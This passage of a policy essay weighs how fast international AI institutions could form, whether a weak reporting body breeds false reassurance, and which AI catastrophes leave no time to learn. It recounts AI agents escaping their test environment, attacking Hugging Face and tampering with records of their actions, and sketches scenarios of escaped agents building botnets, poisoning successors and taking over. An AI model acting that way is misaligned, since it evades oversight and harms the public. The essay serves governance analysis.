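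That last number means nothing, since nobody has such a task to set or could check the result. The extrapolation is unsafe well before that point. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks include too few long ones, so the trend has already reached the limit of what anyone can measure. The doubling time has also changed before, and the two rates in the table give results that differ by a factor of more than seven after 27 months. Growth has depended on spending on chips and data centres, which can't keep multiplying indefinitely, but growth could also speed up if AI systems take over more of the research. Task length also doesn't measure danger, since a model that can work alone for a month may do no harm, while a much weaker one could hack into a hospital.

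The five-month row is much more reliable, because its result hardly depends on the rate. Rules that arrive within half a year will apply to much the same kind of system that caused the incident, while rules that arrive after two years will probably apply to systems that the drafters had not seen.

### What could arrive in time

Hugging Face disclosed its break-in in July 2026. If governments had moved as quickly as they did on the Chernobyl conventions, they would have had a notification text by December 2026, but they have none. At the pace of the chemical schedules, a change would take effect in October 2028. At the pace of the Additional Protocol, states would agree on inspections in July 2032, and the United States would accept them in 2044.

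Only the light steps have a realistic chance of arriving while they still fit the problem. They include duties to warn and to help, decisions that members can take by vote under powers they have already granted, and bodies that leaders can found by declaration, as they did with the Financial Stability Board. All of these have taken less than a year when governments were willing. Changes to a technical annex may take about two years, and can still be useful if the annex describes systems by what they can do. A new treaty that lets foreign inspectors into laboratories would probably come too late for the systems that prompted it, though it might still govern their successors.

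This gives some support to starting small, provided the founding treaty already allows for inspection. A body that receives reports could take on wider reporting, shared investigations and emergency meetings at roughly the speed AI requires. It could not become an inspectorate that quickly unless its founders had already written the power into the treaty and the large states had ratified it. If they leave inspection until after the first serious incident, and that incident comes in 2027, states would not agree on a text until 2033 if they took as long as they did after Iraq.

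## Whether a weak body creates false reassurance

Founders can postpone inspection only if members will still want it later. Critics of starting small fear that a weak body would create false reassurance, reducing the pressure for a strong one. They argue that strong rules would be more likely to arrive in time if governments founded nothing now. That is hard to prove, because governments that want little tend to found weak bodies. A weak body may therefore fail to grow only because nobody wanted more.

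A weak AI body could lower the pressure in four ways:

- Voters hear that an international agency watches over AI, assume that somebody is handling the danger, and stop asking for more.
- Ministers take credit for founding the agency and turn to other business.
- Companies point to their reports to the agency when a parliament proposes a binding law.
- Diplomats refer every later proposal to the agency, where reluctant members can block it.

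Diplomats could do this even if nobody felt reassured. Researchers have tested the effect in experiments on voters and, to some extent, on officials. The evidence on diplomats comes mostly from the history of environmental talks.

### Experiments on mild and strong remedies

Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, tested whether offering people a mild climate policy makes them less willing to accept a strong one. The strong policy was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon. The mild one was a "nudge" (a measure that steers people without forbidding or taxing anything) that put households on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. As they recount in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, they designed the experiments after the economist Richard Thaler pointed out that critics of nudges had offered no evidence of this effect.

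All the choices were hypothetical, and anyone offered both policies could support both. In the first five rows of the table, some participants were offered only the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the last three rows, everyone answered questions about both policies, but the order varied between participants.

| Experiment | People compared | Support for the tax alone, or asked about first | Support when the nudge was also on offer, or came first |
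|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the first study | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, stressing what the tax would cost people | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Costly tax with the energy nudge | about 400 | 45% | 26% |
| Costly tax with a nudge to save for retirement | about 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Questions in a different order | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Same, with graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
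| Last study | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Support for the tax fell when the mild policy addressed the same problem, but not when it was the retirement nudge, so people were not simply reluctant to approve two policies at once. The falls of eight to ten points were not statistically significant on their own, but an analysis that pooled the climate experiments found a clear effect of modest size. Support also fell among the policy school graduates, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy.

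The last study matters most for an AI body because it shows how to prevent the effect. Participants generally rated the nudge as at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. When Hagmann and colleagues told some people that the nudge would have only a small impact, 72 percent supported the tax, the same share as among people who had considered the tax first. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes worked equally well. Neither message reduced support for the nudge, which stayed at about 80 percent.

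A second set of experiments tested mild remedies offered by companies, which are closer to the AI industry's promises. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, told voters, government officials and activists reached with help from the conservation group Audubon about modest voluntary environmental programmes, then measured their demand for government regulation. Hearing about the programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

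Companies can exploit this. In a 2019 piece for Stanford's business school, Malhotra explains that they may exceed legal requirements to signal that they are solving the problem and that heavier rules are unnecessary. He suggests that stock exchanges' circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall sharply, may forestall a tax. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models the contest between activists, firms and regulators mathematically and finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but delays public rules.

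But a weak remedy does not always lower demand for a stronger one. In another pair of experiments, news that companies had changed their practices could increase support for a law requiring the change, depending on people's politics. A company's decision to act can persuade people that the problem is real. If governments founded an AI agency, some voters might conclude that AI is more dangerous than they had thought.

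### From survey answers to treaty talks

Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment for AI, telling half the participants that a weak international body exists and then asking all of them whether they want a strong one. The nearest evidence is indirect. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that people who trusted AI companies more tended to support strong regulation less, but the link was not statistically significant after accounting for how risky they thought AI was. Trust in a company may therefore lower demand for rules by making AI seem safer, and trust in an agency might do the same. But people who trusted government more tended to support regulation more, and a public agency may resemble a government more than it resembles a company.

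In the broadest recent survey, published in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The survey took place in December 2025. Participants chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They also preferred international rules to national ones, but only by about three points. This preference held in Britain, Germany, Brazil, India and South Africa, while Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents favoured national rules.

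This pattern suggests that false reassurance would do the most damage in the middle powers. The public there wants international rules, and a minister could plausibly tell voters that the new agency provides them. That would weaken support for a club of willing states with real inspectors, which is the strong body that those holding out for one have the best chance of getting. The damage would be smaller in the United States and China, where there is little popular demand for international rules and the governments have other reasons for refusing inspectors.

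The experiments differ greatly from a treaty negotiation. Participants answered minutes after reading about the mild policy, whereas voters would have years to hear about an AI agency's failures, or to forget that it existed. A treaty can also let a reporting body become an inspectorate, while a nudge can't become a carbon tax. Most importantly, a fall in public support does not necessarily make governments less likely to agree.

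### Empty institutions

Political scientists have found governments using weak bodies this way in environmental talks. Dimitrov's *Hostage to Norms* (2005) examines why governments keep negotiating about forests without agreeing on rules. He gives two explanations for the hollow bodies that result. Governments feel obliged to deal with environmental problems together, so they can't be seen to walk away from failed talks. Sometimes they also design what he calls "decoy" institutions to prevent real governance.

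Dimitrov later called such bodies "empty institutions", meaning their mandates leave them unable to make or carry out policy. On the Ecopolitics Podcast, he says governments use these bodies against anyone who asks for more, telling them, "We don't need anything else." He has written about three main cases.

The UN Forum on Forests is the clearest example of governments accepting a weak body instead of a treaty. They failed to agree on a forest treaty at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992 and adopted non-binding principles instead. Talks continued for most of the decade, with Canada and others in favor of a treaty and the United States and Brazil against it. In 2000, governments settled on a permanent forum open to every UN member. The Forum adopted a non-binding text on forests in 2007. Governments reviewed the arrangement in 2015 and extended it to 2030, and there is still no forest treaty.

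Governments founded the UN Commission on Sustainable Development after the same summit to review how countries carried out the promises they had made there. It could not make binding decisions, and its 2007 and 2011 sessions ended without an agreed result. Governments replaced it in 2013, after about twenty years.

About thirty leaders drafted the Copenhagen Accord, a text rather than a body, as the 2009 climate summit was failing, and the full conference only "took note" of it. The Accord let each country set its own target, with no penalty for missing it, and gave the leaders something to announce.

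These cases show that governments sometimes found institutions for appearance's sake, but they are weaker evidence that the institutions prevented anything better. The United States and Brazil opposed a forest treaty before the Forum existed, and would probably have opposed one without it. The Forum also did not stop governments from moving much of the work on tropical deforestation into the climate talks. The Copenhagen Accord turned out to have substance, since governments wrote its pledges into formal decisions a year later and made regular pledges a treaty duty in the 2015 Paris Agreement.

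An AI body that receives incident reports would not be empty by Dimitrov's definition, because it could carry out its one task. It could become empty in practice if companies sent no useful reports. Founders who wanted a decoy would probably leave out any enabling clause, require consensus for every decision and give the staff no right to publish. Founders who wanted the body to grow would do the opposite, so outsiders could judge their intentions fairly well from the founding text.

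### How a weak body can raise demand

Some agreements that started weak have become strong, as the Montreal Protocol did, and in a few cases the institution itself helped. In 1979 European and North American governments signed a convention on cross-border air pollution. It set no targets, but it supported a monitoring network that estimated how much sulphur blew from each country into its neighbours, so governments could see who was damaging whose lakes and forests. In 1985 many of the parties agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 percent, and stricter protocols followed.

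The monitoring was only one of the causes. West Germany dropped its opposition to cuts in 1982, after German scientists reported that the country's own forests were dying. Britain and the United States stayed out of the 1985 agreement even though they had the same data. Still, the network gave governments that wanted action a common set of figures, which ministers at a summit could not have produced.

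Incident reports could serve the same purpose if they showed which countries' systems were breaking into other countries' networks. The UN's scientific panel has already done a little of this. Despite having no powers and few resources, it used its first brief to draw attention to the gaps in everyone's information. Its staff and experts have a professional interest in pointing out what they can't see. Reporting has its limits, though. The support unit for the Biological Weapons Convention has collected reports for nearly two decades, and this has not led to inspections.

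Even if governments founded nothing, pressure for regulation could fade as the incidents of 2026 receded, and other arrangements would also reassure people. Critics tend to overlook this when they compare a weak body with a period of undiminished pressure. American politicians can already point to the White House accord as evidence that they have acted. The self-regulatory organization that the leading developers are planning might reassure people more than a public agency would, since voluntary programmes reduced demand for regulation most when a whole industry joined.

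### Whether anyone has used AI bodies against stronger rules

Governments have used this argument in the debate over autonomous weapons. In late 2023 the UN General Assembly voted by a large majority to ask the Secretary-General for a report on these weapons. India and Russia voted against, arguing that the existing talks in Geneva were the proper place for the subject. The unanimity rule was still holding up those talks in November 2026. The argument did not stop the General Assembly from requesting the report, but the existence of the Geneva talks gave opponents a respectable reason to vote no.

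France, Germany and Italy tried something similar in the EU the same year. As negotiators were finishing the AI Act, the three governments proposed that developers of the most general models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Their proposal failed, and the Act imposes legal duties on those developers. In that case, the availability of non-binding alternatives did not prevent a binding law, perhaps because the European Parliament had already voted for one.

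In the United States, voluntary promises did not at first delay stronger rules. Leading AI companies made safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. Three months later, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, a requirement that lasted until Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) warns that such promises can create an "illusion" that a company has taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

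The effect of the September 2026 accord is harder to judge. It cannot have caused Trump's rejection of international oversight, which came a week earlier. Any effect would appear in Congress. Federal proposals already differed on whether testing before release should be voluntary or compulsory, according to the *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), published in June by AIPI, an American advocacy group that polls voters. Lawmakers who prefer voluntary testing can now cite the accord's six signatures.

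American voters do not seem reassured so far. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey found that majorities across the political spectrum think the government has done too little about AI. In a Fox News poll that Balara (2026) reported in May, 77 percent of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* found that 43 percent of adults think the rules AI companies propose for themselves mainly benefit the companies, while 9 percent think those rules mainly protect the public.

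These figures suggest that people can distrust a weak arrangement and still demand a better one. But the polls can't show what demand would have been without the existing institutes and promises, and few respondents are likely to have heard of most of them. In the Fox News poll, slightly more voters assigned a great deal of responsibility to the technology industry than to the federal government. Some of them may be willing to let companies handle the matter, and others may want companies to bear the blame.

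### Safeguards for the founding text

Founders could reduce the danger by writing the body's limits into its treaty. The simplest safeguard is to require every report to state, "This organization does not inspect laboratories, approve AI models or certify that any system is safe." The last climate experiment suggests this could work, since people who learned how little the nudge did still supported it and went back to supporting the tax.

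The sentence would be easy to include, but it would create political problems. Ministers want to announce a success, and some would resist a text that states the body's weakness. Companies might take the body less seriously, and finance ministries could ask why they should fund it. The sentence would also inform only the people who read it, so the head of the body would need to repeat it in every interview after an incident.

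Members could also require the secretariat to publish its shortfalls every year. The most useful figure would be the number of serious incidents that a developer should have reported but that the staff learned about from victims, journalists or independent researchers. The secretariat could add how late the other reports arrived, which members ignored its questions, and which tasks it could not afford, as the IAEA does. Outsiders can do part of this work too. The 2025 analysis of the White House commitments scored 16 companies on 30 indicators each, using only public information.

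Two staff members could probably produce the yearly account for about €330,000, if they cost as much as the OPCW's employees. The loss of candour would be a bigger problem. A company that fears a bad score may not report near misses, and an honest company that reports many may look worse than a secretive rival. It would help to count missed reports but not near misses, and to name a country only after repeated failures.

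To keep companies and diplomats from using the body as an excuse to avoid stricter rules, the treaty could state that members remain free to adopt stricter laws and negotiate stricter agreements elsewhere. The Montreal Protocol has a clause that lets its parties take stricter measures than it requires. An AI treaty could also forbid companies to advertise their reports to the body as proof of safety. Courts and regulators could use such clauses against a company, but a diplomat could still argue that new talks would duplicate the old ones. The clauses would also remove one reason reluctant governments and companies might join, which is the hope of avoiding stricter rules.

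A sunset clause, under which the body closes on a set date unless members renew it, is the most drastic safeguard. It would stop a useless agency from lasting twenty years, as the Commission on Sustainable Development did. But like any power that expires unless renewed, it would give leverage to the members that care least. Experienced staff would start leaving before the date, and the body might close just before it was needed. The secretariat would also be tempted to exaggerate its achievements to win renewal, which would undermine the yearly list of shortfalls.

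A default clause that only required a vote on stronger powers by a set date would keep much of the benefit at less risk. *Change in Global Environmental Politics* (2022) argues that governments rarely invest in remaking an institution until they expect others to do so at the same time, so institutions drift even as the reasons for reform mount. A date in the treaty would give them that expectation. The body would survive whatever the result. If members voted against inspections, however, opponents could claim for years that the question was closed, so the treaty should also set a date for the next vote.

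## Catastrophes too fast, too large or too final to learn from

Scheduled votes and the other ways to enlarge a small body work only if governments can still meet after a crisis and have time to act on what they decide. Some possible AI disasters would rule out one or the other. If such a disaster came first, members would never get to enlarge the body.

### Four ways that learning fails

A disaster can spread faster than people can respond to it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an engineered virus. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to each patient. A government could make the right decision on the day it learned of the outbreak and still be months behind.

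A disaster can also destroy the capacity to respond. States, companies and branches of government keep each other in check only while none of them can vastly out-think the rest. Chan and colleagues describe how a state could use AI to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and how people with secret access to a powerful system could use it to persuade key officials. Governments might still meet afterwards, but they could not enforce anything against whoever had gained the advantage.

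Some harm cannot be reversed. More capable versions of the agents that attacked Hugging Face might keep running outside their developer's computers, in networks that act against human interests and that nobody can fully remove. Chan and colleagues think that, at the extreme, this could lead to human extinction. A large disaster is not necessarily final. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but every government could still negotiate afterwards.

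Finally, a danger can go unnoticed until late. Companies use their newest systems internally first, so AI could take over much of their research before outsiders knew. Meanwhile, a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could "poison" the development of its successors. Governments would have no incident to prompt them to meet. A reporting duty helps more with this problem than with the other three, but it does nothing for harm that is already permanent.

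### The case against smaller steps

MIRI's annotated draft treaty, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, has a footnote about governments that would prefer to start with smaller steps and keep the option of shutting down AI research later. The drafters advise against it. They think the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand" and are not confident that it will get much clearer before it is too late. Their objection to starting small comes down to five premises:

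1. Companies may soon build superintelligence.
2. Nobody knows how to control such a system, so the first one could kill everyone.
3. Earlier incidents may not make the danger plain in time.
4. Even after a plain warning, governments take years to agree on strong rules.
5. A small body cannot stop anyone from building superintelligence.

If all five premises are true, governments should press for a ban now. The second premise matters most, because people could learn from the first failure if they could survive and correct it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) call loss of control the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, and they think that in the 2020s or 2030s developers may build AI smarter than the smartest humans. The record of past crises supports the fourth premise well. If that premise is true and the deadline is short,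 a plan that left strong powers for later would fail even if the warnings were perfectly clear.

MIRI is less hostile to preparation than its footnote suggests. Its staff are working on proposals for governments that insist on smaller steps. Barnett and Scher also favour two stages, in which countries would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, and then use it to halt that work once they had the political will. An enabling clause would likewise have governments create a power before they agree to use it. But the Off Switch would require governments to track specialized chips and be able to enforce a halt, which is far more than receiving incident reports. Barnett and Scher call a world in which governments mostly leave AI companies alone "extremely unsafe", and founding a narrow body would probably not change their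 view much.

Andrea Miotti, who drafted the 2023 treaty with a cap on training, now runs the campaign group ControlAI. Three weeks after OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their reports on the Hugging Face attack, he had a bill in the British Parliament and a draft before members of the US Congress. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) regards the warnings of 2026 as sufficient and wants governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argues that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction, and that a prohibition could leave other AI development alone.

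He does not want a strong international organization either. His 2023 draft committed its parties to negotiating an agency, but he now writes that a ban "does not mean a global regulator". Strong countries would prohibit superintelligence at home, make bilateral agreements with others, and use deterrence and the West's hold over advanced chips to stop anyone else from building it. This plan avoids the slow work of founding an institution. But countries can withhold chips as punishment only after someone detects a breach, and the plan leaves open who would do that.

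### How fast AI might move

Amodei (2026), who heads a leading AI developer, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He warns that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might seize the internet. It would use a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

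Counted from September 2026, that period ends in September 2027, two months before the deadline Guterres has proposed for a multilateral framework on AI risks. But Amodei offers the figure as a worry, not a measurement. It depends on misalignment staying as bad while capabilities grow, and developers have since paused some training to work on that problem. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. That gives Amodei, its chief executive, a reason to make its technology sound powerful, though he has less reason to invite the limits he proposes on his own company.

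Chan and 21 colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published in the same month and explain their calculations in more detail. They define an intelligence explosion as a period in which AI-driven research compresses years of progress into months or less. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that a system doing one day of a researcher's work uses about 500,000. If AI systems reached expert level without needing more computing power to run than they do today, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower.

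Whether progress then speeds up depends on two quantities. One, λ, measures how much extra research labour adds to progress. The other, β, measures how much harder new improvements become to find. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the quality of the software also doubles the effective number of researchers. The growth rate of software quality *A* is then proportional to

*A*^(λ − β).

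Chan and colleagues use historical averages of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

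The result is very sensitive to λ. In two of the three fields of AI research used for the estimates, the 90 percent interval for the ratio λ/β extends below 1, where progress slows. If λ were 0.74 and β stayed the same, each doubling would take about 21 percent longer than the one before, and nine doublings would take about eight years. The 17 months also start only when AI does all the research, which has not happened. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion, though they think newer systems are getting close. Tasks that AI cannot do, training runs of three months or more, or a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent one.

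Forecasters disagree about how much these obstacles matter. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects on the economy will take decades. Their argument is about how slowly organizations adopt new tools, so it is a better guide to jobs than to what a developer's agents might do inside its own laboratory. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a sceptic replying to Miotti denies that AI is near a sharp transition and points out that the same systems could design vaccines as well as viruses. That is true, but people would still need months to make and deliver the vaccines.

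A small body would have time to grow through reviews and votes if the slower forecasts are right, but under the faster ones governments would have less time than they took to add the Novichok agents to the chemical weapons schedules. Chan and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. This supports founding a body with triggers and enabling clauses rather than one that would have to negotiate each new power after a crisis.

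### Replies to the objection

Smaller incidents did come first in 2026, which weakens MIRI's third premise. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody, yet it persuaded the head of a rival company to call for a slower pace. But the agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. If later systems get better at hiding their failures, outsiders may see fewer small incidents just as the danger grows. States have also been slow to act on the warnings, and no international body has gained a new power.

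Another reply is that a capability threshold can strengthen oversight without any disaster. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. A treaty requiring outside evaluators to enter any company whose share passed 10 percent would have applied to Anthropic within those six months, with nobody harmed. But a company measures its own share, and it could change its definitions to stay below a threshold. Chan and colleagues want companies to report standard indicators to governments and independent auditors, who would also need money to make their own measurements. A narrow body would benefit from collecting such indicators along with incident reports, since an incident report cannot reveal a danger that has not yet caused an incident.

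A small body might also lower the risk directly. If someone had noticed and reported the configuration error behind Anthropic's intrusions when they began in April, OpenAI could have checked its own test environment before its agents escaped in July. Shared reports might prevent many such accidents and give researchers time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. People who accept MIRI's second premise would consider this irrelevant, because better test environments would not make a superintelligence controllable.

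The hardest objection for those holding out for a strong treaty is that it may be unobtainable. In September more than 70 British lawmakers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill that Miotti's group backs, which would ban superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the government answered that this was not the right approach. If a government that has its own AI safety institute refuses, Washington and Beijing are unlikely to agree soon. Both resisted even the slower pace that Amodei proposed. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, recounts that Trump refused and that China's state-run Global Times called the idea an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Amodei, who would himself be stopped by a ban or pause on AI development, calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable"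 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

MIRI's supporters can answer that opinion is moving. Miotti points out that the British lawmakers signed within three days of an Anthropic engineer's resignation over the risk of extinction, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill in the United States. But the 70 signatories are a small fraction of the two Houses of Parliament, and waiting is also risky. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, though they concede that advances in AI could make it less effective. The treaty may no longer work if winning political support takes another five years.

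### Three test cases

Suppose a small body has every tool its founders could give it: an enabling clause for inspections, a notification protocol, an annex that members can change by tacit acceptance, special sessions, default clauses, an alarm, a sound budget and a reserve. The table shows how long the main ones would take if their terms followed existing treaties and the draft alarm clause.

| Device | Time it needs |
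|---|---|
| Emergency contacts | Minutes, once somebody knows there is an emergency |
| Alarm from the head of the secretariat | Up to 24 hours after a report |
| Search of developers' records | Another 48 hours |
| Special session of members | About a month |
| Wider annex under tacit acceptance | About two years |
| Inspection under the enabling clause | Until the developer's home state agrees |

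**A contained cyberattack.** An AI agent escapes while an American company is testing it and shuts down cargo systems at ports in three countries. The company cuts it off after two days, and nobody dies.

The body would do well here. The ports would report the attack, the alarm would go out by the next day, and developers elsewhere would look for traces of the same agent. The reserve would pay for investigators to compare the ports' records. Within about a month, members could meet and adopt rules for isolating tests, if the founding treaty let them do so by vote. They could also begin widening the annex to cover any model with the same hacking skill. The enabling clause is the device most likely to fail, since Washington could choose not to ask for an inspection. Investigators would then see the damage but not how the company had run its test. Still, states would have survived a clear warning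 and would have a body through which to respond.

**A possibly engineered pandemic.** A new virus spreads through several countries. Scientists disagree about whether anyone engineered it, and there are rumours that its maker used a chatbot.

The alarm fails first, because the draft clause covers only AI systems that break into computers. Founders could add suspected help with a biological weapon, but someone would still need grounds for the suspicion. If the head of the secretariat accepted weak evidence, developers could search their records, but a careful attacker would have left them nothing to find. Meanwhile, if 100 people had the virus when doctors noticed it and cases doubled every four days, about 18,000 would have it by the time a special session met a month later.

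The body's slower mechanisms would still be useful, since they do not depend on finding a culprit. Members could add models with dangerous biological skills to the annex without deciding where this virus came from, much as the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention listed Novichoks without agreeing on who had used them. A default clause would tighten reporting on its set date whatever the scientists concluded. But governments that wanted AI to help design a vaccine might resist any new limits, and their money would go to hospitals. The body could have helped most before the outbreak, by requiring outside testers to check models for such skills before release, which a body that only received incident reports would not have done.

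In one scenario, a developer loses control of its AI agents over a weekend. On Friday evening, the agents copy themselves out of the developer's servers and begin building a botnet like the one Amodei describes. At noon on Saturday, a telephone company reports strange traffic.

The head of the secretariat would have until noon on Sunday to declare an emergency, and developers would have until noon on Tuesday to finish searching their records. These delays are not pessimistic, since OpenAI needed a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The clause would also require the developer to disconnect its system, but that would not stop copies already running on other people's machines.

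MIRI's annotated draft has a faster procedure than any of these. The head of its agency could change the limits on training immediately if waiting posed a security risk, and the change would last thirty days unless the agency's council extended it. That would do little here, because limits on training would not stop a system that had already escaped. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments agree with data centre operators in advance on how to pause particular AI workloads. That could work on Friday night while the agents were still in a few large data centres, but it would be much less useful once they had spread to ordinary computers. The emergency contacts might also fail if they depended on the internet, so the body would need telephone or radio links that did not.

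Governments could probably recover from the botnet that Amodei describes, at enormous cost, and would then be more willing than ever to enlarge the body. If nobody could remove the agents, a special session would come too late. To prevent either outcome, duties such as testing dangerous agents on isolated networks and keeping someone on hand who could shut them down would have to be in force beforehand.
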